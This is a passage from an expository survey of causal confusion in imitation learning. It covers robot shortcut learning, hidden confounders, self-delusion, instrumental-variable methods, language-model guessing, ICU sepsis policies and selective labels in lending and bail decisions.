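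De Haan and colleagues therefore use a small number of trials. With n features, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train one network to provide a policy for every set by hiding a random set of features at each training step and telling the network which ones are hidden. The agent then acts for a few episodes using different sets, and the reward from each episode counts for or against the features it used. The method therefore has to estimate only one weight per feature, so 30 features require 30 weights even though they form over a billion sets. Alternatively, an available expert can label the situations on which the candidate policies disagree most.

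In MountainCar and Hopper, the method found the right features and nearly matched the control clones' score within tens of episodes. DAgger, the method from the previous section that collects expert labels for situations the agent encounters, needed hundreds of labels to do well in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. Trials also worked in the Atari games, but expert labels did not, probably because agreement with the expert predicts reward imperfectly.

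The method assumes that each feature is either a cause or irrelevant, which isn't true of a single pixel. For Atari, de Haan and colleagues first trained a network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers that were meant to describe separate things. To test how much this separation mattered, they mixed the features in MountainCar by rotating them. The average score fell from −137 to −145 with trials and from −140 to −165 with expert labels. The method also requires letting the agent act, as DAgger does.

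A developer who already knows which feature is misleading does not need trials. Wen and colleagues discourage the clone from copying the previous action by training it against a second network. The clone compresses the recent history into an internal summary, from which it predicts the next action. The second network is trained to recover the previous action from that summary, and the clone is penalised when the recovery succeeds. The next action is usually similar to the previous one, so a summary that is useful for predicting the next action will also contain some information about the previous one. The second network therefore also receives the true next action, so that the penalty applies only to whatever else the summary contains about the previous one. The full method also limits how much information the summary can carry.

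This raised the clone's average reward from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper, where the expert scored 1,780, and from 592 to 1,296 for the walking robot, where the expert scored 2,428. DAgger did about as well overall with 100 expert labels and considerably better with 1,000. A version of the method without the limit on information had more than ten times the ordinary clone's error on held-out Hopper data but earned more than twice the reward, so a developer choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would have picked the lower-scoring one. The method did not significantly improve clones that worked from images, which is a serious limitation for driving.

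Park and colleagues' method is designed for images and doesn't require the developer to know what is misleading. A network first learns to describe each image with a limited vocabulary of visual codes, and similar objects tend to get the same code. During training, the method selects each code with a probability of 50% and hides every part of the image that has a selected code. The clone then can't depend on any one object, whether it's a scoreboard or an approaching car.

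Park and colleagues tried this on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human's score, the mean rose from 73.2% to 105.6%. The median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%, so a few games account for much of the improvement. Hiding random blocks of the image, without regard to objects, raised the mean to 91.7%. In the driving simulator CARLA, the share of completed routes rose from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn, and from 18% to 30% on longer routes with moving obstacles.

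Hiding objects at random makes the clone rely on more of the image, but doesn't identify what causes the expert's actions. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tries to remove misleading features entirely by controlling how each demonstration starts. The developer randomizes the starting state, such as the car's position and speed, and records what the expert does. If the expert responds to a feature that reflects the state, some part of the starting state should be statistically related to both the feature and the expert's next few actions. If no part is related to both, the method hides the feature from the clone.

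Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, given enough data and certain assumptions, this procedure never hides a real cause. It may leave some misleading features in place, but randomising the start reduces their number. The proof assumes that the expert reacts to the same things throughout the task, reacts within a known time, and isn't misled by irrelevant features. The developer also needs a record of the underlying state and a description of each image as separate features. An ordinary log of human driving doesn't qualify because drivers chose their own starting conditions, including when to set off and on which road, and those choices may also have influenced how they drove.

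### Robots that follow the camera instead of the instruction

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Developers train them largely by cloning, on very large collections of demonstrations. These models can also go wrong by ignoring the instruction. If each task in the collection has its own typical background or camera angle, the model can identify the task and predict the demonstrated movements from the images alone. Robotics researchers usually call this shortcut learning.

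*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports cases of this kind of copying. When three models were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead. They had trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million episodes that combines many separately recorded datasets. The spoon task came from one of these datasets and the can task from another.

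Xing and colleagues trace the problem to the way such collections come about. Each contributing dataset covers a few tasks, in a few places, from a few angles, and the datasets hardly overlap visually. Suppose a collection has two equally large parts with no tasks or viewpoints in common, and that within each part, viewpoint and task are independent. The strength of the association between viewpoint and task in the whole collection, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

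association = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety within the parts: the entropy of the tasks plus the entropy of the viewpoints, in bits, summed over both parts. If each part has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the association is 1, so the viewpoint gives the task away completely. If each part has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, C is 8 and the association falls to 0.33.

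Letting the parts share tasks and viewpoints also helps, but the proportions matter. Xing and colleagues give a bound that falls to zero whenever both parts contain the same tasks and viewpoints, which can't be right in general. Suppose 90% of episodes in one part involve task A and 90% use the left camera, while in the other part both figures are 10%. Both parts contain the same tasks and viewpoints, but across the whole collection an episode filmed by the left camera has an 82% chance of showing task A.

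Adding variety carelessly can make a model generalize worse. In one simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving every task its own viewpoint. The model's success rate on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

They also tested a real robot arm with π0, a vision-language-action model already trained on large robot datasets. They trained it further on two objects, each filmed by a different camera, and then swapped the cameras. The model succeeded in 20% of trials and scored 0.6 on a scale of shortcut use, where 0 means none. After they added demonstrations with a third object filmed by both cameras, success rose to 75% and shortcut use fell to 0. Generating artificial views of the original demonstrations from the other camera's position raised success to 55% and lowered shortcut use to 0.15. These additions also gave the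 model more data, which might explain some of the improvement.

*PERTURBOT* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the quantity of training data alone has little effect. The researchers tested a robot that had to put a named object into a named container. In separate trials, they checked whether it would reach for a distracting object near its wrist camera, and whether it would keep lifting after its gripper had closed on nothing. They started with π0.5, a successor to π0, trained on 500 demonstrations.

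| Training | Correct object in correct container | Took the distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| Twice the demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| Wrist camera removed | 26% | 12% | 88% |
| PerturBot | 84% | 20% | 24% |

Lifting an empty gripper is a form of the copycat problem. In successful demonstrations, the gripper closes and then lifts, and no demonstration shows it reopening after a miss. The model therefore can't learn from them that its next action should depend on whether the gripper is holding something. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of successful demonstrations from 125 to 1,000, the ordinary model's rate of lifting after an empty grasp fell only from 86% to 80%.

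PerturBot changes the training data in three ways. It inserts distracting objects into the wrist camera's images, away from the path of the grasp, so that the recorded action remains correct. It replaces brief instructions with ones that specify details such as which hand should grasp which mug and where. It also adds segments of random movement and failed attempts, relabeled to describe what the robot actually did.

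Each change mainly reduced the fault it was meant to address. The added segments alone lowered lifting after an empty grasp from 82% to 44%, while the same amount of extra successful demonstrations lowered it only to 80%. When the robot did hold the object, the full method barely changed how often it lifted (94% before, 92% after). With 50 test cases the margins of error are wide, but the difference between 42% and 84% is well outside them. However, relabelling can't show the robot how to recover from a missed grasp unless somebody recorded a recovery.

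### Changing the model instead of the log

Two models can learn very different things from the same demonstrations. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) trained several vision-language-action models on two simulated tasks, each shown from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. In 99% of trials, π0 attempted the task associated with the viewpoint instead of the one it was instructed to do. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did this, but it completed the instructed task in only 10% of trials. When its underlying vision-language model was replaced with an older version, SmolVLA followed the viewpoint 45% of the time. A stronger vision-language model didn't necessarily prevent the error, since the one with the best general benchmark scores produced a robot model that often followed the viewpoint.

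Inside the models, the visual cue pushed the planned action towards the wrong task in the early layers. Later layers could use the instruction to correct this, some models better than others. Gerigk and colleagues tried to strengthen the influence of language with a method called task scrubbing, which resembles the one for past actions. A second network tries to identify the task from the visual features alone, and training keeps altering those features to make this harder, so the instruction becomes the more stable guide to the task.

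With swapped viewpoints, π0's success rose from 0% to 48%, and its rate of shortcuts fell from 99% to 0%. Its performance on the original combinations barely changed. The method was less reliable for π0.5. It worked in two of three training runs and lowered average success on the original combinations from 66% to 45%. On a real robot, the variant of SmolVLA with the older vision-language model went from following the visual cue in every swapped trial to following the instruction in every one, but each method was trained only once.

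These results are somewhat optimistic. The scrubbing strength has to suit each model, and Gerigk and colleagues chose it partly by measuring success on swapped combinations. A developer with only the original log has no such examples, and Gerigk and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to choose the strength without them. The method also needs a task label for each demonstration, and it was tested on only two tasks at a time.

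In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) separate the task from its appearance before the robot model learns to act. They alter video clips so that the same movement appears with different viewpoints, backgrounds and lighting, and different movements appear under the same conditions. From these clips, one network learns to describe what is happening and another how it looks. The robot model then learns to predict the first network's description of what will happen next and uses this prediction to choose its action.

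In tests on a real robot with the pairings of viewpoint and target colour swapped, the robot followed the instruction in 80.2% of trials, up from 29.7%, and took shortcuts in none, down from 47.2%. A version that used a description of the present instead of the future did about as well (83.3%, with no shortcuts), so separating the task from its appearance was enough to prevent the shortcuts. Predicting the future helped somewhat when Kim and colleagues altered the images in other ways.

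In a simulated benchmark with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds and image noise, the method averaged 69.1%, compared with 57.7% for the best competing model. The same robot model trained on the same altered clips, but without the separate descriptions, reached 38.2%. But on the unaltered benchmark, the competing model scored 95.3% and the new method 81.6%. Some of that gap may come from ignoring appearance, since a background can be irrelevant in one task and useful in another. The method covers only visual shortcuts, not demonstrators' habits or regularities in how people word instructions.

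### Finding the fault before the agent acts

None of these problems would be so troublesome if developers could detect them from the log. Since held-out accuracy can't do this, Liu and colleagues propose testing a model with pairs of edited inputs. Some edits should make no difference to the action, such as adding an object away from the robot's path or rewording the instruction. Others should change the action by a known amount, such as naming a different object. With R as the average response to edits that should make no difference, and S as the share of the required change that the model makes when it should, both between 0 and 1, the score is

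GroundFscore = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A model that makes 80% of the required changes (S = 0.8) and responds to irrelevant ones with a strength of 0.1 (R = 0.1) scores 0.85. A model that ignores its input has R = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores 0. Counting both matters because removing the wrist camera made the robot much less likely to take the distractor, but also much worse at its task.

Across 36 trained models, ranking by this score correlated at 0.72 with how well the models avoided these faults on the real robot, compared with 0.31 for ranking by ordinary task success. The test doesn't require the model to control a robot, but a log alone isn't enough. For each edit that should change the action, an expert has to demonstrate the right movement from the same starting point under both conditions. The experimenter therefore sets a feature directly and observes the expert's response, like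 the mechanic with the brake light.

All these methods also depend on the clone's input containing the real cause of the person's action. If a driver brakes on hearing a horn but the log contains only video, no choice of visual features will reproduce the driver's rule.

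## When the human knew something the log left out

If the log omits the horn, a clone can at best learn to brake as often as the driver did in scenes that look the same, so it brakes at the wrong moments. A clone that matches the logged frequencies perfectly can therefore do worse than the human. In the hospital example, the clone achieved only 71.25% survival.

### When a copy can match the expert

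*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an extreme example. A drone films a highway from above and records the cars' speeds and positions (Z) and whether a driver accelerates (X). The driver also watches the tail light of the car in front (L), which the drone can't see. Nobody records how well the driver's choice turns out (Y).

In a simplified version, each of these is 0 or 1. The driver accelerates when Z and L are equal and holds back when they differ, which is always the right choice and scores 1. But the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever Z is, so in the log the driver seems to choose at random, accelerating half the time. A perfect clone therefore chooses at random with equal odds and scores 0.5 on average. A cleverer learner wouldn't help, since every rule that uses only Z averages 0.5.

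Zhang and colleagues work out when a copy can avoid this. Draw a graph with an arrow from each variable to everything it directly influences, then delete the arrows that leave X. Any connection that remains between X and Y comes from something other than the action's own effect. A copy can match the expert if the imitator can see some set of variables, before acting, that blocks all of these remaining connections:

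X ⊥ Y | Z, in the graph without the arrows out of X

The imitator should then copy P(x | z), using only the variables in that set. If no such set exists, no method of computing a policy from the log will match the expert in every world that fits the graph.

| Graph | Arrows | What still connects X and Y | Can a copy match the driver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Z → L, Z → X, L → X, Z → Y, L → Y, X → Y | X ← L → Y, which Z can't block | No |
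| Passes | The same, without L → Y | Only paths through Z | Yes, by copying P(x \| z) |

In the passing graph, the driver reacts to the light, but the light doesn't affect how well the action turns out. The driver and the clone have the same average result, the sum of P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z), because the result no longer depends on why anyone chose x. But people usually pay attention to things because they affect the result, so most hidden reasons probably belong in the first row. We can't tell from the log which graph is right, because it contains neither L nor Y.

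Imitation is sometimes possible even with a failing graph. If the action affects Y only through an intermediate result that the log records, the imitator can look for a policy that makes this result as common as it was under the expert. This works only if the analyst can calculate from the log how each policy would affect the intermediate result.

The condition also explains why using everything in the log can be a mistake. In a second highway example, the tail light has no direct effect on Y, but the log also records whether a car on the left brakes. That car responds to the tail light and to the weather, and the weather also affects Y. When the left car brakes, bad weather is more likely if the light is off than if it is on. Using the left car as an input therefore links the driver's action to the weather, although the two are otherwise unrelated. A clone that used both the light and the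 left car missed the driver's distribution of results by 0.29, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match, while a clone that ignored the left car missed by 0.002.

These examples have one decision each. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the condition to a series of decisions, and again shows that it is necessary and sufficient. Applying it exactly to a long task is impractical, because every step can depend on the whole history. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming that hidden influences reach back only a few steps and work the same way throughout. This makes it possible to solve a short version of the task and reuse the answer at every step.

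They tested this on simulated robots crossing mazes. In the ant maze, wind pushes a four-legged robot about. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass plays the same part as the left car above, so the causal methods leave it out. In the humanoid maze, tremors and a vibration sensor replace the wind and compass. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal when the wind or tremors differed from those in the training data.

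| Maze | Expert | Ordinary clone | Clone without the misleading sensor | Best causal method with practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 0 | 77.9 | 90.7 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 0 | 39.8 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The methods in the last column also let the robot practise in the simulator, so they need more than a log. While the wind still matched the wind in the demonstrations, methods that used the compass did about as well as those that didn't, and occasionally better, so testing under the original conditions would not have exposed the fault. The robot's missing orientation breaks the strict condition, so Tagor and colleagues had no guarantee of matching the expert. The method also needs someone to supply the causal graph.

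### Treating one's own choice as evidence

An agent that lacks the expert's knowledge can make a second mistake after it has acted. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. The log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The opened box in the log always contains the prize.

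A model trained on the log correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. To imitate the expert, it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, but it is right only half the time. The model has treated its own random choice as if an informed expert had made it, which Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

Let θ be the box that holds the prize. The two predictions are

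P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ | a) = 1

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ) = ½

The first is right when watching the expert, whose choice reveals θ. The second is right when the agent chooses, because its choice reveals nothing about θ. The repair is to treat the agent's own past actions as do(a) and to learn only from what follows them. After action a and observation o, the agent should update its beliefs with

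P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The usual formula for conditional probability has an extra factor, P(a | θ), for how likely the expert was to choose a. The agent has to leave that factor out for its own actions.

The error can survive repeated failure. Ortega and colleagues also describe a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. An imitator that doesn't know which arm is best starts by giving each a 20% chance. Its belief that the first arm it pulls is the best should then change as follows.

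| Moment | Own pull treated as evidence | Own pull treated as do(a) |
|---|---|---|
| After pulling, before the result | 60% | 20% |
| After a payout | 82% | 43% |
| After no payout | 33% | 8% |

When the imitator counts its own pull as evidence, a failure on the first pull still raises its estimate of the chance that the arm is best, from 20% to 33%. This is because the expert was six times as likely to pull the best arm as any particular other arm, while a failure is only three times as likely from an arm that isn't the best. In Ortega and colleagues' three sample runs of 20 pulls, the imitator settled on a wrong arm twice. With the correction, it tried more arms and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of all three runs.

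The correction requires a model of what the expert knew, and a log doesn't provide one. Ortega and colleagues show that an agent can learn the right behaviour without such a model if it acts during training and an expert who knows θ labels each step with the action they would have taken. DAgger collects the same kind of label, but it was originally designed to handle unfamiliar situations. Here the agent needs the labels no matter how flexible the model is or how much data it has.

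When only a log is available, training breaks down as soon as the agent chooses differently from the expert. The rest of that episode shows what followed the expert's action, not the agent's. Switching to another episode that starts with the agent's action doesn't help, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that episode. Ortega and colleagues left this problem open, but thought that solving it would require explicit assumptions about the hidden factor.

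### Working out the missing context from what happens next

If the hidden fact stays the same and keeps affecting what the agent sees, the agent may be able to infer it. For example, an agent can tell how heavily loaded a truck is from how slowly it accelerates. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which a hidden fact is fixed at the start of each episode and the history gradually reveals it.

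An agent trained on situations it reaches itself can provably match the expert's average reward in the long run, provided that the history eventually reveals enough about what the expert knew, the agent's model can use that information, and early mistakes are recoverable. The agent will make mistakes at the start, but they stop mattering over a long enough episode. The guarantee for a clone trained only on the log is weaker because it adds up errors from the start of the episode. On some tasks, a clone's early errors do continue to hurt its performance throughout. Both kinds of agent fail when the hidden fact changes at every step and leaves only a brief trace, because it is out of date by the time they infer it.

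Swamy and colleagues tested imitators on the five-armed machine for 2,000 pulls, varying how often the expert erred and how often the feedback was wrong. The imitator that treated its pulls as interventions matched the expert unless the feedback was pure noise. The other imitator matched the expert in some settings, but in others, sometimes only slightly different, it chose an arm at random and stayed with it, which was the right arm one time in five.

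The odds above show why the change is so abrupt. When feedback is wrong 25% of the time, a failure is three-to-one evidence against an arm, which is too weak to cancel the six-to-one evidence for the arm that the imitator takes from its own choice to pull it. If feedback were wrong only 5% of the time, a failure would count 19 to one against the arm, and the imitator would switch arms. A developer can't easily tell in advance whether the feedback in a real task is reliable enough for that to happen.

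The same thing happened with simulated robots that had to run at a target speed only the expert could see. One robot's imitator was told whether it was running too fast or too slow, and another's learned the target after 200 steps. Giving agents trained by ordinary behavioral cloning the last five steps of history lowered their average reward, even though the history contained clues to the target. With DAgger, history caused no such drop, and it eventually helped the agent predict the expert's actions. Another reason for the copycat problem is therefore that the agent's own past actions don't reveal the target as the expert's do.

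In a hospital, an agent could in principle infer from a patient's response to fluid what the doctor already knew from the patient's history. But learning to do this would require, as DAgger does, a good simulator or practice on real patients.

### Removing noise that even the expert didn't know about

Some hidden factors have effects that the agent should not try to copy, such as a gust of wind that moves a drone in ways the pilot never intended. The log records this movement as the pilot's action. These errors would average out if they were brief and unrelated to anything else. But wind that lasts has also affected the drone's current position, so the position is correlated with the error in the recorded action.

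Suppose a drone's position s is its distance from where the pilot wants it, and the pilot always tries to correct half of that distance. The log records

a = −0.5 × s + u and next s = s + a

where u is the wind. Let u be the sum of this step's fresh gust and the previous step's, with all gusts independent, normally distributed and equally strong on average. When the drone is 4 metres to the right, it is often because a gust to the right is still blowing. The pilot is trying to move it 2 metres back, but the average recorded movement is only 1 metre. A clone therefore learns to correct a quarter of the distance instead of half, however long the log is.

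An instrumental variable solves this by providing variation in the position that is unrelated to the current wind. The drone's previous position works here because the current gusts hadn't yet affected it. When the drone was 4 metres to the right one step earlier, it is now 3 metres to the right on average, and the average recorded movement is 1.5 metres to the left. Dividing the average movement by the average current position gives −0.5, the pilot's real rule. A valid instrument must be related to the current situation, be unrelated to the current noise, and have no direct effect on the action.

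If the wind lasts longer, the previous position is no longer a valid instrument, and the analyst has to use an earlier one. In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) try to determine from the log how far back to go. Starting with the most recent earlier state, they use each state as an instrument to estimate a rule, then subtract the rule's predictions from the recorded actions. They accept the state as the instrument if what remains is statistically independent of it.

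In three simulated control tasks, with noise lasting three to seven steps, this method picked a valid instrument more than 80% of the time given enough demonstrations, and about 90% in the two tasks with continuous control. The resulting policies predicted the expert's actions better and earned more reward than ordinary clones and earlier instrumental-variable methods. But Zeng and colleagues prove that the test can't work when all relationships are linear and all noise is normally distributed, because every candidate then passes, so it wouldn't help with the drone above.

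Decisions in real logs may reflect both unintended noise and facts that only the expert knew. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of airline tickets. Staff set profit margins using their knowledge of seasons and events, which the log omits. Operating costs that the staff don't know about then push the final price up or down. The agent should infer the season from the history but ignore the effect of costs.

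If the noise lasts at most k steps, the history up to k steps ago can serve as the instrument. The agent's policy π should then satisfy

E[a − π(history) | history up to k steps ago] = 0

so that, given the older history, its errors average to zero. The method first trains a model to generate the last k steps from that older history. It then trains the policy to predict the expert's actions from the generated histories, which no longer contain the particular noise that affected each action.

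With 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, this method came closest to the expert in a simulated ticket market and three robot tasks. Ordinary clones, with or without history, did little better than random in the ticket market. A method that removed the noise but ignored the expert's private knowledge fell in between. The advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. In the ticket market it had almost disappeared at k = 20, because events 20 steps ago reveal little about the current season.

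These results assume that the noise simply adds to the expert's intended action and that the developer knows how long the noise can last. Shao and colleagues say the method doesn't suit every setting and single out healthcare, where hidden factors typically act in more complicated ways. Their guarantee still allows the loss to grow with the square of the task's length, and it includes a term for whatever the expert knew that the history doesn't reveal. Shao (2025) also warns that real data may not satisfy the strong assumptions that instruments require, in a doctoral thesis covering the same method, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*.

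### Language models and facts only the writer knew

A written answer can also depend on something the log omits. Suppose a company's staff answer questions about deliveries while looking at the order files, and the log contains the questions and replies but not the files. The files determine both what the staff write and whether it is true, so this case has the same failing graph. The staff never write "I don't know" because they can look up the answer. If a delivery could arrive on any of ten days with equal probability, a language model trained on these replies and given no files will name a day every time and be right one time in ten.

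The same reply can be harmless to a model that already knows the fact, because the model then has the same knowledge as the writer. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this idea. The researchers trained a Google PaLM 2 model to answer factual questions and varied how many of the answers it already knew. The model learned unfamiliar answers more slowly, and its errors on other questions rose roughly in proportion to the number of unfamiliar answers it had learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of the added errors. This fits the idea that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to guess, though the training may also have overwritten things it knew.

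*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that some false statements are a statistical consequence of learning to imitate text, even if all the text is true, because a model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from a pattern. But it attributes the persistence of guessing largely to later training and tests that give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. On this account, developers can discourage guessing by penalising wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance. A log of good answers contains no wrong answers to penalise, so imitating it doesn't discourage guessing in this way.

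Self-delusion could make a wrong guess worse. Once a model has written that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, it predicts the next sentence partly from that one. In the log, such sentences were good evidence of the delivery date because the person writing them had seen the file, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence too. Ortega and colleagues argue that a language model should treat its own words as interventions and the user's words as observations. They also warn that retraining a model on text it generated would reinforce its errors. Their argument is mathematical, and they report no experiment with a language model. They expect the problem to be small when the conversation contains enough information about what the writer knew, which suggests giving the model the order files.

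### Copying the withdrawal of treatment

In intensive care, the missing fact can be the purpose of treatment. When a patient is very unlikely to recover, doctors and family may decide to stop life-sustaining treatment and keep the patient comfortable. Staff then reduce or stop vasopressors while the patient is getting worse. If the log omits that decision, it appears to show doctors responding to severe illness by treating it less.

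Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, looked for this in two models trained on sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, an earlier database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV. The first model learned to copy clinicians' doses using the patient's condition, previous doses and a measure of future reward. The second was not given previous doses, and its training combined copying with learned action values. The first copied the clinicians much more closely, with a squared error of 0.0098 on held-out patients, compared with 0.0742 for the second.

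The researchers then varied each test patient's lactate across 15 levels, from low to extremely high, and left everything else unchanged. Lactate in the blood tends to rise in severe sepsis, and guidelines recommend using it to guide resuscitation, so treatment should generally increase with it. The second model's treatment rose steadily, by about 10% in total. The closer copy's treatment fell to about 15% below its starting level at moderate to high lactate, then partly recovered at extremely high lactate.

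In another test, they either lowered blood pressure alone or also raised heart rate and lactate, a combination that indicates a more dangerous condition. The closer copy gave nearly the same vasopressor doses in both cases. On MIMIC-IV patients, without retraining, it gave lower doses in the more dangerous case. The second model gave higher doses in the more dangerous case on both databases.

Ren and Liao attribute the closer copy's behaviour to comfort care, which is plausible but not established. Their data had no labels for comfort care, so they couldn't check whether the pattern disappeared without those patients. The lactate test used one of five training runs and created some combinations of measurements that real patients may never have. It also combined fluids and vasopressors into a single measure, so it doesn't show which of the two fell.

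The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding previous doses either. In the copying part of the second model's training, errors counted 21 times as much when the clinician had given a dose as when they had given almost none. This alone could have made the model give less weight to withdrawn treatment.

Previous doses could be an especially dangerous input once an agent sets doses itself. In the log, a falling vasopressor dose in a deteriorating patient is good evidence that someone has chosen comfort care. If an agent lowers the dose by mistake, it may treat its own reduction as evidence of that decision and lower the dose again. Ren and Liao's tests changed measurements in recorded histories but didn't let the models continue from their own doses, so they couldn't show whether this would happen.

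An agent needs a record of which patients have chosen comfort care, because their measurements can be identical to those of patients who want full treatment. Without that record, an agent trained always to give more treatment as lactate rises would act appropriately for patients who want full treatment, but would also impose treatment on those who have chosen comfort care.

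## When past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded

Every patient in the hospital examples had an outcome, whichever treatment they got. In many other logs, such as the earlier lending records, one of the decisions leaves no outcome. This is called the selective labels problem. An employer, for example, finds out how well a candidate works only if it hires them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and others, uses the example of bail, where a defendant can fail to return to court only if the judge releases them.

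Let D be 1 if the person made the decision that reveals the outcome, such as approving a loan, and 0 otherwise. Let Y be 1 if the borrower defaults. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a model trained on the recorded outcomes learns P(Y | X, D=1), the default rate among applicants somebody already approved. A lender who has to decide about new applicants needs P(Y | X). The two are related by

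P(Y | X) = P(D=1 | X) × P(Y | X, D=1) + P(D=0 | X) × P(Y | X, D=0)

The log supplies everything on the right except the last factor, which is how often the refused applicants would have defaulted.

### A loan that looks safe on file

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have identical files. Half impress the loan officer at interview, and 10% of that half would default. Of the other half, 50% would default. The officer approves 90% of the first half and 10% of the second, and records nothing about the interviews.

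| Applicants | Number | Approved | Defaults in the log | Defaults if the bank approved everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impressed the officer | 500 | 450 | 45 | 50 |
| Did not | 500 | 50 | 25 | 250 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 70 (14%) | 300 (30%) |

If a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default costs it $4,000, the bank breaks even at a default rate of 20%. The officer's 500 loans earn $150,000. An agent trained on the log estimates a 14% default rate for this kind of file, so it approves all 1,000 applicants and expects the bank to earn $300,000, but the bank loses $500,000.

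Testing the agent on held-out loans would not reveal the mistake, because the officer approved those too and 14% of them also default. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), Alexander D'Amour of Google DeepMind describes how the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve.

The usual correction for an unrepresentative sample is to weight each labelled case by 1/P(D=1 | X), so that approved applicants with rarely approved files count for more. This can correct only for reasons for approval that are recorded in the log. Here every applicant has the same file, so every labelled case gets a weight of 2 and the estimate stays at 14%.

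De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that reweighting often fails even when the log contains everything the person knew. Reweighting requires overlap, meaning that similar cases sometimes received different decisions, but experts all make the same decision in some kinds of case. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, in which case the log has no outcomes after release to reweight.

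### Comparing an algorithm with judges

A defendant whom one judge jailed might have gone free under another. If a court assigns cases roughly at random, its judges see a similar mix of defendants, and the lenient judges' records include outcomes for the kinds of defendants whom strict judges jail. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and their co-authors used such records to compare algorithms with judges, in a procedure known as contraction.

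Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 fail to return to court. A strict judge releases 80 of 100, of whom 14 fail to return. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk, and the analyst removes the ten riskiest, as if the court had jailed them too. If six of those ten were among the 18 who failed to return, 12 failures remain among 80 people. Both the strict judge and the lenient judge combined with the algorithm jail 20 people, but the combination has two fewer failures. The analyst doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 90 people.

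Contraction can test what happens if the court jails more people than the lenient judge did, but not what happens if it releases someone the lenient judge jailed. It also makes the algorithm look somewhat better than it is. The ten people the lenient judge jailed stay in jail throughout, and the judge may have jailed them because of something said in court that was not in the algorithm's data.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied machine learning to bail decisions in New York City and used the quasi-random assignment of judges as one of several ways to deal with the missing outcomes. In one simulation, following the algorithm's risk ranking lowered crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or lowered the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime,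 and the court could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

The jailing figure probably rests on weaker evidence than the crime figure. To jail that many fewer people, a court would have to release many whom the judges jailed, so an analyst has to estimate their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar files. The loan example shows how wrong such estimates can be when the decision-maker saw something the file omits. But hidden information would have to be very useful to the judges to eliminate a gain of this size, and the comparison between strict and lenient judges gives some evidence that it isn't that useful.

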